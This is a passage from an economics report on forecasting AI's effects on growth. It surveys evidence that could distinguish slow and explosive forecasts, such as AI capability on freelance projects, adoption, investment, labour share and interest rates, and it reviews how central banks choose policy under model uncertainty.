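The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that an explosion would be equally likely to begin at any time in the next fifty years. Ten years of experience would barely reduce the disagreement among the three planners.

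Raising the prior on the fast camp's forecast from 1% to 5% raises the mean by 0.6 points, which is more than Acemoglu's, Arnon's and the OECD team's central estimates of AI's effect, but leaves the 90th percentile almost unchanged. At a prior of 20%, the 90th percentile equals the fast camp's central forecast. Between-model variance makes up 69% of total variance at a prior of 1% and 91% at 20%, so most of the stated uncertainty comes from a probability the planner supplied.

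Growth economists often reduce the effect of a prior by placing a second prior over its possible values. This works when data can update the second prior. Without such data, a planner who finds priors of 1%, 5% and 20% equally reasonable would end up with their average, 8.7%, which is no better supported than the original three.

Equal weights don't solve the problem, because they favour whichever method has the most papers. Steel describes "dilution" priors, which divide the probability equally among theories and then among the models within each theory. These priors remove the advantage of having more papers, but the planner still has to decide what counts as a separate theory and whether an untested one deserves an equal share.

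Raising a 1% belief in explosive growth to 20% takes evidence that favours it by 25 to 1. It would take at least seven years of output data to separate even Goldman Sachs' estimate from Acemoglu's by 20 to 1, which is a weaker standard. Planners who disagree this much will have to look at indicators other than output if they want to settle the matter before they see how growth turns out.

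## Evidence that could tell the models apart sooner

It would take years of output data to tell even the more distinct forecasts apart, but the models also make different predictions about what happens before growth speeds up. Before AI can change GDP much, it has to be able to do paid work, and firms have to find it cheap enough to use. The table compares what three kinds of forecast imply for seven indicators. It omits Roodman's extrapolation, which predicts only output.

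| Indicator | Task-based estimates | Comparisons with electricity and computers | Growth models with full automation within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability on paid work | limited to a minority of tasks | improves over decades | approaches all human work |
| Adoption by firms | about 25–60% after ten years | about half after twenty years | follows capability closely |
| Saving per task | 27–40% | no specific prediction | approaches the whole cost of labour |
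| Investment in computing | no specific prediction | a boom like that of the 1990s | a large share of output |
| Research output per researcher | unchanged | a temporary rise at most | rises with computing power |
| Labour's share of income | roughly stable | roughly stable | falls steeply |
| Long-term real interest rates | almost unchanged | a small rise | a large rise, once investors expect the boom |

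### Capability on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work AI can do from start to finish. It uses 240 completed projects, most of them from freelancers, including architectural designs, games and data analyses. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the original brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The system succeeds only if its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

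In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026. Three other recent leading models in the same table score between 18% and 21%, about half that score.

The index leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Its projects are therefore probably easier for AI than the average job. But a project counts as a failure even if AI does nine-tenths of it well, so the score understates how much AI can help.

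Acemoglu's estimate has AI affecting 4.6% of tasks after ten years. On Korinek and Suh's 5-year path to full automation, counted from May 2023 in equal steps, machines would have automated 70% of the remaining human tasks by November 2026. On their 20-year path, they would have automated 18%. AI can already do 41% of these freelance projects, which would be well short of the faster path even if all human work resembled them. If a third of human work did (an invented figure), AI could do about 14% of all human work. The slower path is still possible, but this comparison depends heavily on the invented third. With a tenth, AI could do only 4%.

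In the slow scenario of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, AI can do half of day-long freelance software jobs by the end of 2030. AI has already succeeded on 41% of a set of longer and more varied projects, which suggests that it has reached roughly that level on digital work four years early. The moderate scenario also requires robots that can work in any US home. Anthropic's model scores 65% on a set of robot tasks, up from 28% for the previous version, but these tasks are simulated. Progress could therefore end up well ahead of the moderate scenario in digital work but behind it in household robotics.

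This is strong evidence against estimates based on AI staying at its 2023 level, but much weaker evidence for explosive growth, because the surveyed economists expected moderate growth even with far more capable AI.

### How forecasters have responded

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its forecasts of AI capability have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey round held at the end of 2025, found that benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

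The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey round in which the same thing happened. When the round opened in April, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

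Panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most changed their answers by less than one level.

The panel also gave a probability that very capable AI arrives by a given date, which the growth models lack. The question defined such AI as outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. The definition excludes physical work, which full automation would include, and the panel answered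 six months before the 41.3% result.

Small changes in wording can move such dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines. A planner who used the first date in a model that needs the second would expect the boom 69 years too early.

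Growth forecasts have stayed moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the summer 2026 round, the median expert expected rapid AI progress to bring growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The AI experts in the 2025–26 survey expected about the same for the US.

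### Adoption and cost savings

Adoption is far behind capability. In May 2026, AI Frontiers cited US Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors used AI. That fits the OECD team's low adoption path, but it also fits a fast one, since a technology that eventually spreads quickly can have similarly low adoption at first. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether use is accelerating in regulated, labour-intensive sectors such as health care. If AI could do nearly all the freelance projects by 2028 and hospitals and law firms still hardly used it, the economists who expect organisations to change slowly would have a much stronger case.

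The share of working hours in which people use AI may be a better measure than the share of firms that use it. In Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz cite a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate of 1.3% to 5.4% for late 2024. Experts expect about 18% by 2030, though their forecasts vary sharply with the pace of AI progress. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz recommend producing the estimate regularly and linking it to economic outcomes. Nobody can currently connect a firm's use of AI to its prices, staffing and output.

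For cost savings, Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when a client always chooses the cheapest acceptable option:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs ÷ sum of the human costs).

Autoflation can be much lower than the success rate. If AI completed 41% of projects at almost no cost, autoflation would be 41% if those projects had the average price of $633, but only 13% if they were all $200 projects.

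When AI does a whole project, the saving can be far larger than the 27% Acemoglu assumed from experiments in which AI helped a worker. Suppose AI takes over 41% of the tasks he counts as exposed and saves 90% of their labour cost, which is an invented figure. His formula then gives

0.20 × 0.41 × 0.90 × 0.57 = 4.2%

over ten years, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. This is six times his estimate and near the middle of the OECD team's 2024 range. Firms would have to use AI wherever it works to achieve it.

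Anthropic charges 20% less per unit of text for its latest model than for the previous version, even though the newer model's success rate on freelance projects is more than twice as high. This is further evidence that Acemoglu's figure of 23% for the share of exposed tasks worth automating is too low.

### Spending on computing

Capital spending by the five largest builders of AI data centres was $200 billion in 2024 and should approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). In December 2026, Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies planned to spend $500 billion more than their 2026 total.

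These sums are far below the $25 trillion that GATE's default settings imply for 2025. This is strong evidence against those settings, but much weaker evidence against versions of GATE in which full automation comes later.

The boom looks more like the one in the 1990s. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz calculate that investment in information equipment, software and research was adding about one percentage point to US growth by early 2026, just below the 1999 peak. Yet total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, partly because housing investment has fallen. Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay finds this surprising, because a country with a great opportunity for future growth should invest more overall.

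Investment is also a poor guide to what AI will produce, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody needs it. Macroeconomists in the survey that Econbrowser describes see a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next recession. A planner who treats growth during the construction boom as proof of higher productivity could be badly wrong when construction slows.

### Research output

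If AI can automate research, discoveries should start to increase with spending on computing and stop depending on the number of researchers. AI Frontiers proposes this as the main test and found no sign of a change by May 2026. US patents per researcher had not obviously increased, and drug approvals were no faster.

This favours the low forecasts only slightly, because patents appear years after the research behind them and drugs have to go through clinical trials however quickly they were designed. AI's ability to do scientific work is improving much faster than patent and drug statistics could show. On one benchmark of scientific computing tasks, the score of Anthropic's model rose from 53% to 75% between two versions.

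AI research should show the change earlier, because software experiments are quick and the same companies build and use the systems. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research or can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. The companies can best measure how much of their research is automated, but they have commercial reasons not to share the result. On software projects, Anthropic says its latest model can run engineering work for days.

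### Jobs and labour's share of income

Unemployment may be one of the last indicators to react. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz point out that the economists in the 2025–26 survey expected almost the same unemployment rate under slow and rapid AI progress. The economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to change mostly over decades. A central bank that relied on these figures would have to set policy long before they showed which scenario had arrived. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* also expected slow change. Their median forecasts in mid-2026 were for US employment to be up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035.

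Data on particular groups of workers might show an effect sooner, but the studies that Cecchetti and Schoenholtz review have mixed results. One found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Another found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. A third found that most of the change so far was in what people do within their jobs, which could explain why occupational data show so little. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz therefore suggest following workers as they move into and out of jobs.

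Wages offer another test. If Acemoglu is right that AI will stay limited to easier tasks, copywriters' pay should fall relative to nurses' pay. If AI can progress to harder tasks, pay gaps between occupations should narrow. AI Frontiers reported in May that the gaps were not narrowing. This is only weak evidence for Acemoglu, because AI could hardly have affected nurses' pay by then.

Labour's share of income should be more sensitive than output. In Korinek and Suh's formula it is

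[(1 − Φ)² ÷ L] ÷ [Φ² ÷ K + (1 − Φ)² ÷ L],

where Φ is again machines' share of tasks, K the machines and L the workers. With their starting values, this gives 66%. If Φ rose from 61% to 70% before firms could build more machines, labour's share would fall to 46%, while output would rise by only 19%. Doubling the number of machines would then bring labour's share back to 63%, because the remaining human work would become scarce again. A sharp fall would therefore be good evidence of rapid automation, but a stable share could also mean that investment is keeping up.

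The official figure for US businesses outside farming was 55% in early 2023. That is a useful baseline for measuring later changes, but it is too early to reflect much use of generative AI.

### The interest-rate test

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation). In the standard model,

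real interest rate = ρ + η × expected growth of consumption,

where ρ and η describe people's preferences, as in Korinek and Suh's growth formula. With their values of 4% and 2, the rate is 8% when growth is 2% and 40% when growth is 18%. Even the first figure is well above actual real rates, so the change is more informative than the level. Each extra point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate.

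Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this relationship to test whether investors expect transformative AI. They found that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. They concluded from the low long-term rates of the early 2020s that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. Fear of an AI catastrophe would not explain the low rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save, which would also push rates up. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields mostly fell, although news of faster growth should have raised them.

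The 2026 evidence also gives little support to explosive forecasts. The Minneapolis Fed attributes high nominal rates to the fight against inflation and finds that AI is only moderately heating up the economy. Its economist Cristina Arellano adds that growth concentrated in technology may affect interest rates less than other growth, because the sector makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption.

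The test measures only what investors believe, and they may be wrong. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may also save more, which would push rates down even if they expected the economy to boom. Interest rates also respond to inflation and to the cost of building data centres, so a rise would not necessarily mean investors expected faster growth.

The test is also insensitive to small probabilities. Suppose investors think that growth might jump from 2% to 18% in ten years and stay there. The table applies the same model to an inflation-adjusted bond that makes a single payment in thirty years.

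| Investors' probability of the boom | Rise in the bond's real yield, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.6 |
| 100% | 19.4 |

If explosive growth happens, people will be so rich that the payment from a thirty-year bond will be worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of this lowers the bond's price today by about 10%, which raises its yield by only about a third of a percentage point. Ordinary movements in interest rates could easily hide a change of that size. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth likely, but they can't show whether investors put the chance at 1% or 10%.

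### Why productivity figures can mislead for years

Measured productivity can be a misleading early signal, because a new technology can lower it before raising it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units, and the firm then assigns 10 of them to reorganise its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians do not count the reorganisation as output. When the 10 workers return and the firm produces 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third. That overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is a return on the earlier reorganisation work.

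Weak productivity growth could mean that AI achieves little or that firms are still learning to use it. In early 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that AI's productivity gains had begun. Fortune (2026) reported his finding that a small group of heavy users were automating whole processes and finishing in hours what used to take weeks. He also cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

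Cecchetti and Schoenholtz point out that US output per hour started growing faster after 2023, before the surge in AI investment, so the new equipment came too late to explain it. Existing AI tools could have contributed. If people worked 27% faster in the 1.3% to 5.4% of hours in which they used AI in late 2024, output per hour would have been about 0.4% to 1.5% higher. An increase of 1.5% would explain a noticeable part of the pickup, but 0.4% would explain hardly any.

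GDP also misses much of the value people get from AI, because it includes only what users and advertisers pay. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts estimated the average US chatbot user would want about $450 a month to give up AI.

Revisions cause a further delay. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz compared early and current estimates of the US output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustainably produce. Over 111 quarters, the average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 of them the early estimate had the wrong sign. Every early estimate from 2002 to 2014 was too pessimistic, by an average of 1.5 points.

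Statistical estimates of trend output eventually catch up with a one-time rise in output, but they can lag behind a change in the growth rate for years. They are also least reliable for the most recent data. If AI permanently raised the growth rate, official estimates of what the economy can produce would probably be too low for much of the following decade.

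## How central banks choose policy when models conflict

Central banks set interest rates every few weeks, long before official productivity estimates are settled, and their models often make conflicting assumptions about how the economy works. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s. A central bank has to choose a policy rather than a forecast, so differences between models matter only if they change what the bank should do.

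### Doing less when the effect of a policy is uncertain

In 1967, the economist William Brainard considered a policymaker who knows how far the economy is from its target but not exactly how strongly the policy works. If one unit of policy closes b units of the gap on average, with a variance of v, a policy of size r gives

expected squared miss = (gap − b × r)² + v × r².

The first part is the average miss. The second is the unpredictability that the policy itself adds, which grows with the size of the policy. The total is smallest when

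r = [b ÷ (b² + v)] × gap.

If b is 1 and v is 0.25, the best response is 80% of full size. It closes only four-fifths of the gap on average, but it lowers the expected squared miss from 0.25 to 0.20 because the result varies less.

Uncertainty about future shocks has no such effect. Barlevy's *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010) shows that these shocks add the same amount to the squared miss whatever the bank does, so it should act on its average forecast as if that forecast were certain. This limits the use of Brainard's formula in planning for AI, because the forecasts differ on how fast output will grow and mostly leave out how strongly interest rates affect the economy.

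Central bankers have still often used the argument. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate." According to Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), Jerome Powell compared the principle to starting with a smaller dose when a medicine's strength is unknown.

The closest precedent for AI comes from the 1990s. *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* (Jefferson, 2024) describes how the Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, suspected that new technology was raising productivity growth but had no hard evidence. Unemployment was so low that many forecasters expected inflation to rise. Greenspan persuaded colleagues to wait one more meeting, and then another. Inflation fell from above 2% in 1996 to below 2% in the next two years, the economy added 9.3 million jobs, and the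 Fed raised its rate only once. Waiting carried little risk because the Fed could reconsider at its next meeting, which was never far away, but a pension fund or a power company can't revise its decisions so easily.

### When caution backfires

Brainard's formula leaves out what people expect the bank to do. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, add these expectations and find that caution can make things worse.

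Suppose the natural rate of interest, the real rate that keeps the economy in balance, falls by 1 percentage point. A 1-point cut would offset the fall, but the central bank is unsure of its policy's effects, so it closes only 80% of any gap. If nobody expected the fall, the bank cuts by 0.8 points and inflation ends up 0.2 points below target.

If people did see it coming, they also expect a weak response and therefore lower inflation. Firms set their prices accordingly, so inflation falls further and the bank has a larger gap to close. This stops when inflation is 0.25 points below target. The gap is then 1.25 points, and 80% of that is a 1-point cut. A bank that ignored its uncertainty would have made the same cut and hit its target.

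The same thing could happen in the opposite direction during an AI boom, because faster expected growth raises the natural rate. If people see the boom coming and the bank raises rates too little, it ends up making the full increase anyway, with inflation above target. Dupraz and colleagues find that when people adjust their expectations slowly, the bank can be cautious at first but must eventually adjust rates in full.

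Uncertainty about how long a shock will last can also justify a stronger response. Suppose either 50% or 90% of this year's inflation shock will remain next year, with equal probability, and the bank must choose one rule for reacting to past shocks. In Barlevy's version of this problem, the bank minimizes its expected loss by offsetting 82%, more than the 70% average of the two possibilities, because persistent shocks build up and errors do more damage when persistence is high.

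The European Central Bank seems to have acted on similar reasoning in June 2026, when it raised its rate by a quarter of a point while the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England left theirs unchanged. *Acting under uncertainty* (Erik Jones, 2026) says the bank's main concern was that firms and households would start building higher inflation into wages and contracts. Inflation had passed 10% after the bank delayed acting earlier in the decade.

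Central banks may also need to act strongly in a crisis. In late 2008, the Fed quickly cut its rate to almost zero. Jefferson suggests that the Fed acted more forcefully because it knew it might soon be unable to cut further. Brainard's original paper also made an exception for cases where the strength of a policy is correlated with the shocks it has to offset, since a larger move can then reduce overall uncertainty.

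### Guarding against the worst model

Brainard's formula requires probabilities for how strongly a policy might work. Robust control, a method that economists borrowed from engineering, does not. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, describe a decision maker who has one model but distrusts it, and who wants a policy that works well in a whole set of models around it. Svensson (2007), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, writes the choice as

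minimise over policies f: [maximum over models m of V(f, m)],

where V(f, m) is the loss from policy f if model m is true.

Barlevy explains the idea with a puzzle from the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker walks one mile into a forest from a long straight road, falls asleep, and wakes up not knowing which way the road is. The hiker could walk a mile in any direction and then circle the spot where they woke up, which always reaches the road but can take up to 7.28 miles. A better path always reaches it within about 6.40 miles, and the hiker can choose that path without assigning a probability to any direction.

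If the bank in Brainard's problem knows only that b lies between two positive limits, the robust policy is the gap divided by the midpoint of those limits. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, the bank responds in full. Raising the upper limit to 3.5 halves the response, however unlikely the high values are.

If the lower limit is below zero, so that the policy might do harm, the robust choice is to do nothing. A small change in the lower limit can therefore change the policy abruptly. With limits of 0.01 and 1.99, the bank responds in full, and with limits of −0.01 and 1.99, it does not respond. The worst-case squared miss barely changes, from 0.98 with the full response to 1.00 with no response. But if b turned out to be 1, the full response would have closed the gap.

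Early studies of robust control mostly recommended stronger action than a bank would take without uncertainty. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Stock, 2000) found this in most of its cases. Barlevy attributes the result to the models, not to robust control itself. In the example with uncertain persistence, the robust response is 77%, stronger than the 70% compromise but weaker than the 82% response based on probabilities.

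The usual objection to robust control is that it assumes an implausible opponent, who sees the bank's policy and then picks the model in which that policy does the most damage. In Svensson's example, the worst model always lies on the edge of the set of models considered. The policy therefore depends on where the economist put that edge, and can be determined by a model that hardly anyone believes.

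Barlevy replies that nobody can call the worst case unlikely without probabilities, and that a policy designed for it usually works well in similar cases. This is a good defence of worst-case planning for the hiker, who knows that the road touches a circle with a one-mile radius around them. It is weaker for an economist choosing which models to include, because leaving one out already means judging it too unlikely to matter.

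Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, has two further objections. First, planning for the worst case can violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a planner who would prefer plan A after learning that an AI boom is coming, and also after learning that none is coming, should prefer A before knowing. People who break this rule may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Barlevy regards this as a matter of taste, because many people who understand the problem still dislike gambles with unknown odds.

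The other objection is more serious for AI forecasts. Sims argues that economists applied robust control to small uncertainties, such as the exact coefficients of one model, while making firm assumptions about the large ones. Similarly, someone could vary every input in Acemoglu's formula within reasonable limits without including the possibility that machines replace most workers. The resulting policy would be robust only across forecasts of slow growth.

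Sims would still calculate the robust policy, then work out what beliefs would justify it and ask whether they are sensible. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, did this with four models that the European Central Bank used. Protecting against the worst of the four reduced expected performance only moderately. But to justify this protection, a policymaker would have to put most of the weight on one model.

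### Rules tested in rival models

Instead of varying one model, economists can write down a rule for setting interest rates and test it in several models. The best-known rule, which John Taylor published in 1993, is

interest rate = natural rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap,

with the output gap in percent. A first-difference rule instead uses inflation and output to set the change in the interest rate from its last value.

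Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, compared rules in four models of the economy, including one that the Federal Reserve's staff used. For each model, they calculated the best available combinations of stable output and stable inflation. A first-difference rule designed for one model came very close to the best results in the other three. More complicated rules could match one model more closely but typically did poorly in the others.

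All four models assumed that people form expectations rationally, so the test may have been too easy. *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) used three models that differ much more. Output and inflation depend on what people expect to happen in the forward-looking model, only on the past in the backward-looking model, and on both in the third. In the forward-looking model, a 1-point rise in the real interest rate directly lowers output by 1.59% in the same quarter. In the backward-looking model, a 1-point rise that has lasted a year lowers output by only 0.10% in the following quarter, although the effect then builds over several years.

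Rules that were robust around one model could be disastrous in another. "Super-inertial" rules, under which any rise in the interest rate leads to still larger rises later unless inflation or output falls, work well in the forward-looking model. People there expect the later rises and cut their spending at once, so the bank rarely has to carry out those rises. In the backward-looking model, nobody reacts to expected policy, so the bank keeps raising rates, overshoots, and makes the economy unstable.

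Levin and Williams then looked for simple rules that worked in all three models, first by minimising the average loss and then by minimising the largest loss. Rules that change interest rates fairly gradually did well in all three, so long as the bank aimed to stabilise both output and inflation. When it aimed to stabilise only inflation, no simple rule worked in all three.

They explain the successful compromise by fault tolerance, their term for how little is lost when a policy differs from the best one. Large departures from the best rule do little harm in the forward-looking model but much more in the backward-looking one, so a good compromise has to stay closer to the backward-looking model's best rule. For example, suppose the best settings in two models are 0 and 1, and the same error causes nine times as much loss in the second model. If the models are equally probable, the setting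 with the lowest expected loss is 0.9 rather than 0.5. The loss from errors can therefore matter as much as the probability of each model.

Others have weighted the models by how well they fit the data. Brock, Durlauf and West argue in *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments* that policymakers should not judge a policy within a single model, because they are uncertain which model is right. They applied this approach in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation* (2004) to 64 backward-looking models and 64 that also include expectations, according to *Comments on Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*. Taylor's rule was robust, but rules that also respond to the previous interest rate may stabilise the economy better.

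A rule can still fail in a model that nobody tested. *Realtime Model Uncertainty in the United States* examines successive versions of the Fed's model from 1996 to 2003 and calculates the best rule for each. The changes between versions were surprisingly large, and the paper concludes that earlier research may have overstated how robust simple rules are. If one institution's model could change that much in seven years, a rule that works in every 2026 model may not work in the models of 2033.

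### Potential output that nobody can observe

Taylor's rule also requires two numbers that nobody can observe directly, the natural rate of interest and potential output (the level of output the economy can sustain). Orphanides and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, studied what happens when a central bank misjudges the natural rates of interest and unemployment. In a model of the US economy estimated on data from 1969 to 2002, underestimating these errors did much more harm than overestimating them. The worst mistake was to adopt a policy that would be ideal if the errors were small.

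AI could cause this kind of error. Suppose it raises potential output by 3% and the bank doesn't notice. Output is at its sustainable level, but the bank thinks it is 3% too high, so Taylor's rule sets the interest rate 1.5 points too high. Inflation falls until it is 3 points below target, where the rule's response to low inflation cancels the error.

A difference rule can avoid this if it responds to the change in the output gap rather than its level. An error that has stopped growing no longer affects the rule, and the bank keeps lowering its rate until inflation returns to target. Carl Walsh (2004), in *Implications of a Changing Economic Structure for the Strategy of Monetary Policy*, also finds that difference rules seem to do well when banks have poor information about the output gap.

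A lasting rise in growth is harder to handle. If AI adds 1 percentage point a year to potential growth and the bank never notices, the error in its estimate of the output gap grows by 1 point every year. Inflation then keeps falling under Taylor's rule, but settles 1 point below target under a difference rule that gives equal weight to inflation and the change in the gap. That persistent shortfall gives the bank a reason to revise its estimate of growth.

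### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage thought that planning for the worst case was too pessimistic, and in 1951 proposed minimax regret instead. The regret of a plan in a scenario is

regret = cost of the plan − cost of the best available plan in that scenario.

The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between a plan's loss and the smallest loss possible under any plan in the same scenario. Suppose plan A would lose 100 in a depression and nothing in normal times, while plan B would lose 99 and 20. Someone planning for the worst case would choose B, which loses 1 less in a depression, but someone minimising regret would choose A, because its largest regret is 1 and B's is 20. Regret excludes harm that no plan can prevent, so it is useful for scenarios such as a collapse in which every budget would fail.

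According to Barlevy, the economist Charles Manski has applied minimax regret to choosing treatments for groups whose members may respond differently. As of 2010, nobody had used it for macroeconomic policy.

The best-known weakness of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose plan A leads to a loss of 3 if growth is slow and 5 if it is fast, while plan B leads to losses of 7 and 0. The largest regrets are 5 for A and 4 for B, so the planner picks B. Now add plan C, with a loss of 0 if growth is slow and 20 if it is fast. C has the largest regret, so the planner rejects it, but it lowers the smallest possible loss under slow growth from 3 to 0. That raises B's largest regret to 7 while A's stays at 5, and the planner switches to A. A planner who uses minimax regret should therefore list only realistic plans.

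A planner who has some idea of the probabilities can use them without settling on one. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a person might consider a range of probabilities and judge each plan by the least favourable one. Such a person dislikes ambiguity, meaning unknown odds. In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme version, which in terms of losses is

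minimise: sum over sets of probabilities i of [wᵢ × φ(expected loss under i)].

The weight wᵢ is the planner's degree of belief in the i-th set of probabilities. The function φ gets steeper as expected losses rise, so high expected losses count disproportionately.

For example, a planner might find a 1%, 5% or 20% chance of explosive growth equally plausible and expect being unprepared to cost 100. The expected losses are then 1, 5 and 20. A planner who averages them would pay up to 8.7 for complete protection. If φ squares the expected losses, the limit is 11.9, and under Gilboa and Schmeidler's method it is 20. How strongly a planner dislikes ambiguity is a preference, like risk aversion, so economists can't say which of these three amounts is right.

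### When the models differ tenfold

| Approach | Probabilities required | Other inputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainard's formula | average and variance of the policy's effect | size of the gap | can backfire when people expect caution |
| Robust control | none | one reference model, a limit on how far to depart from it, costs | the edge of the set decides the policy |
| Rules tested in rival models | optional | several complete models, costs | may fail in an untested model |
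| Minimax regret | none | scenarios, plans, the cost of each plan in each scenario | an unused plan can change the choice |
| Ambiguity-averse expected utility | several possible sets | costs, strength of aversion | the strength of aversion is a matter of taste |

Brainard's formula and robust control work best when the models are close together. Suppose the policy's effect, b, has two equally likely values and the gap is 1.

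| Possible values of b | Brainard's policy | Share of gap it closes | Robust policy | Share of gap it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.99 | 89% or 109% | 1.00 | 90% or 110% |
| 1 or 10 | 0.11 | 11% or 109% | 0.18 | 18% or 182% |

Both policies nearly close the gap when the two values are similar, but no single policy works for both values when they differ tenfold. A central bank could still make a small move, see how the economy responds, and correct its policy at the next meeting. Svensson likewise recommends learning about the economy before committing to a rule. But a planner can't learn how much AI will add to growth in 2035 by making a small change to this year's budget.

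Acting on the average forecast also works badly when the forecasts are far apart. In the standard model, expected growth of 2% implied a real interest rate of 8%, and expected growth of 18% implied a rate of 40%. A bank that gives the fast case a 5% chance and acts on the average would set a rate of 9.6%, which is 1.6 percentage points too high if growth is slow and about 30 points too low if it is fast.

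Simple rules do better because they respond to what happens, but they have limits. If the natural rate rose from 8% to 40% and a central bank using Taylor's rule kept assuming 8%, inflation would have to reach 66% before the real interest rate reached 40%. A difference rule needs no estimate of the natural rate and would keep raising the interest rate while inflation stayed above target, but it might still react too slowly to prevent years of high inflation.

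The models that Levin and Williams tested differ sixteenfold in the direct effect of interest rates on output, yet some simple rules worked in all of them. In each model, the bank was trying to keep a fairly stable economy close to the same targets. A tenfold disagreement about growth is harder to deal with than a tenfold disagreement about how strongly a policy works, because economies growing at 2% and 18% would need different tax systems, pensions and power grids.

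Planners can still test one plan in every model, even if the interest-rate rules don't apply to them. They can calculate what each budget would cost in each kind of economy and look for a budget that is acceptable in all of them. Fault tolerance is especially useful here. If preparing for fast growth costs little when growth stays slow, but being unprepared would be very expensive, the plan should include most of the preparation even if fast growth is unlikely.

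Minimax regret also works when the models are far apart, but it is a poor way to choose a growth forecast. Suppose growth will be either 2% or 18%, and the loss is the square of the forecast error. Minimax regret then selects a forecast of 10%, whatever the probabilities. If a planner gives fast growth a 1% chance, the expected loss is 64 from planning on 10% and 2.6 from planning on 2%. Minimax regret is more useful for comparing actual policies, such as building a power plant now or paying for the right to build it later, because their costs can differ greatly between scenarios.

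## How central banks and budget offices have treated AI

Official forecasters rarely use a formal rule to weigh rival models. Most publish one central forecast, called a baseline, and describe the uncertainty around it with a fan chart or a few alternative scenarios. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) have included small estimates of AI's effects in their baselines. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) have mostly described AI's possible effects without committing to a number.

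### Fan charts and scenarios

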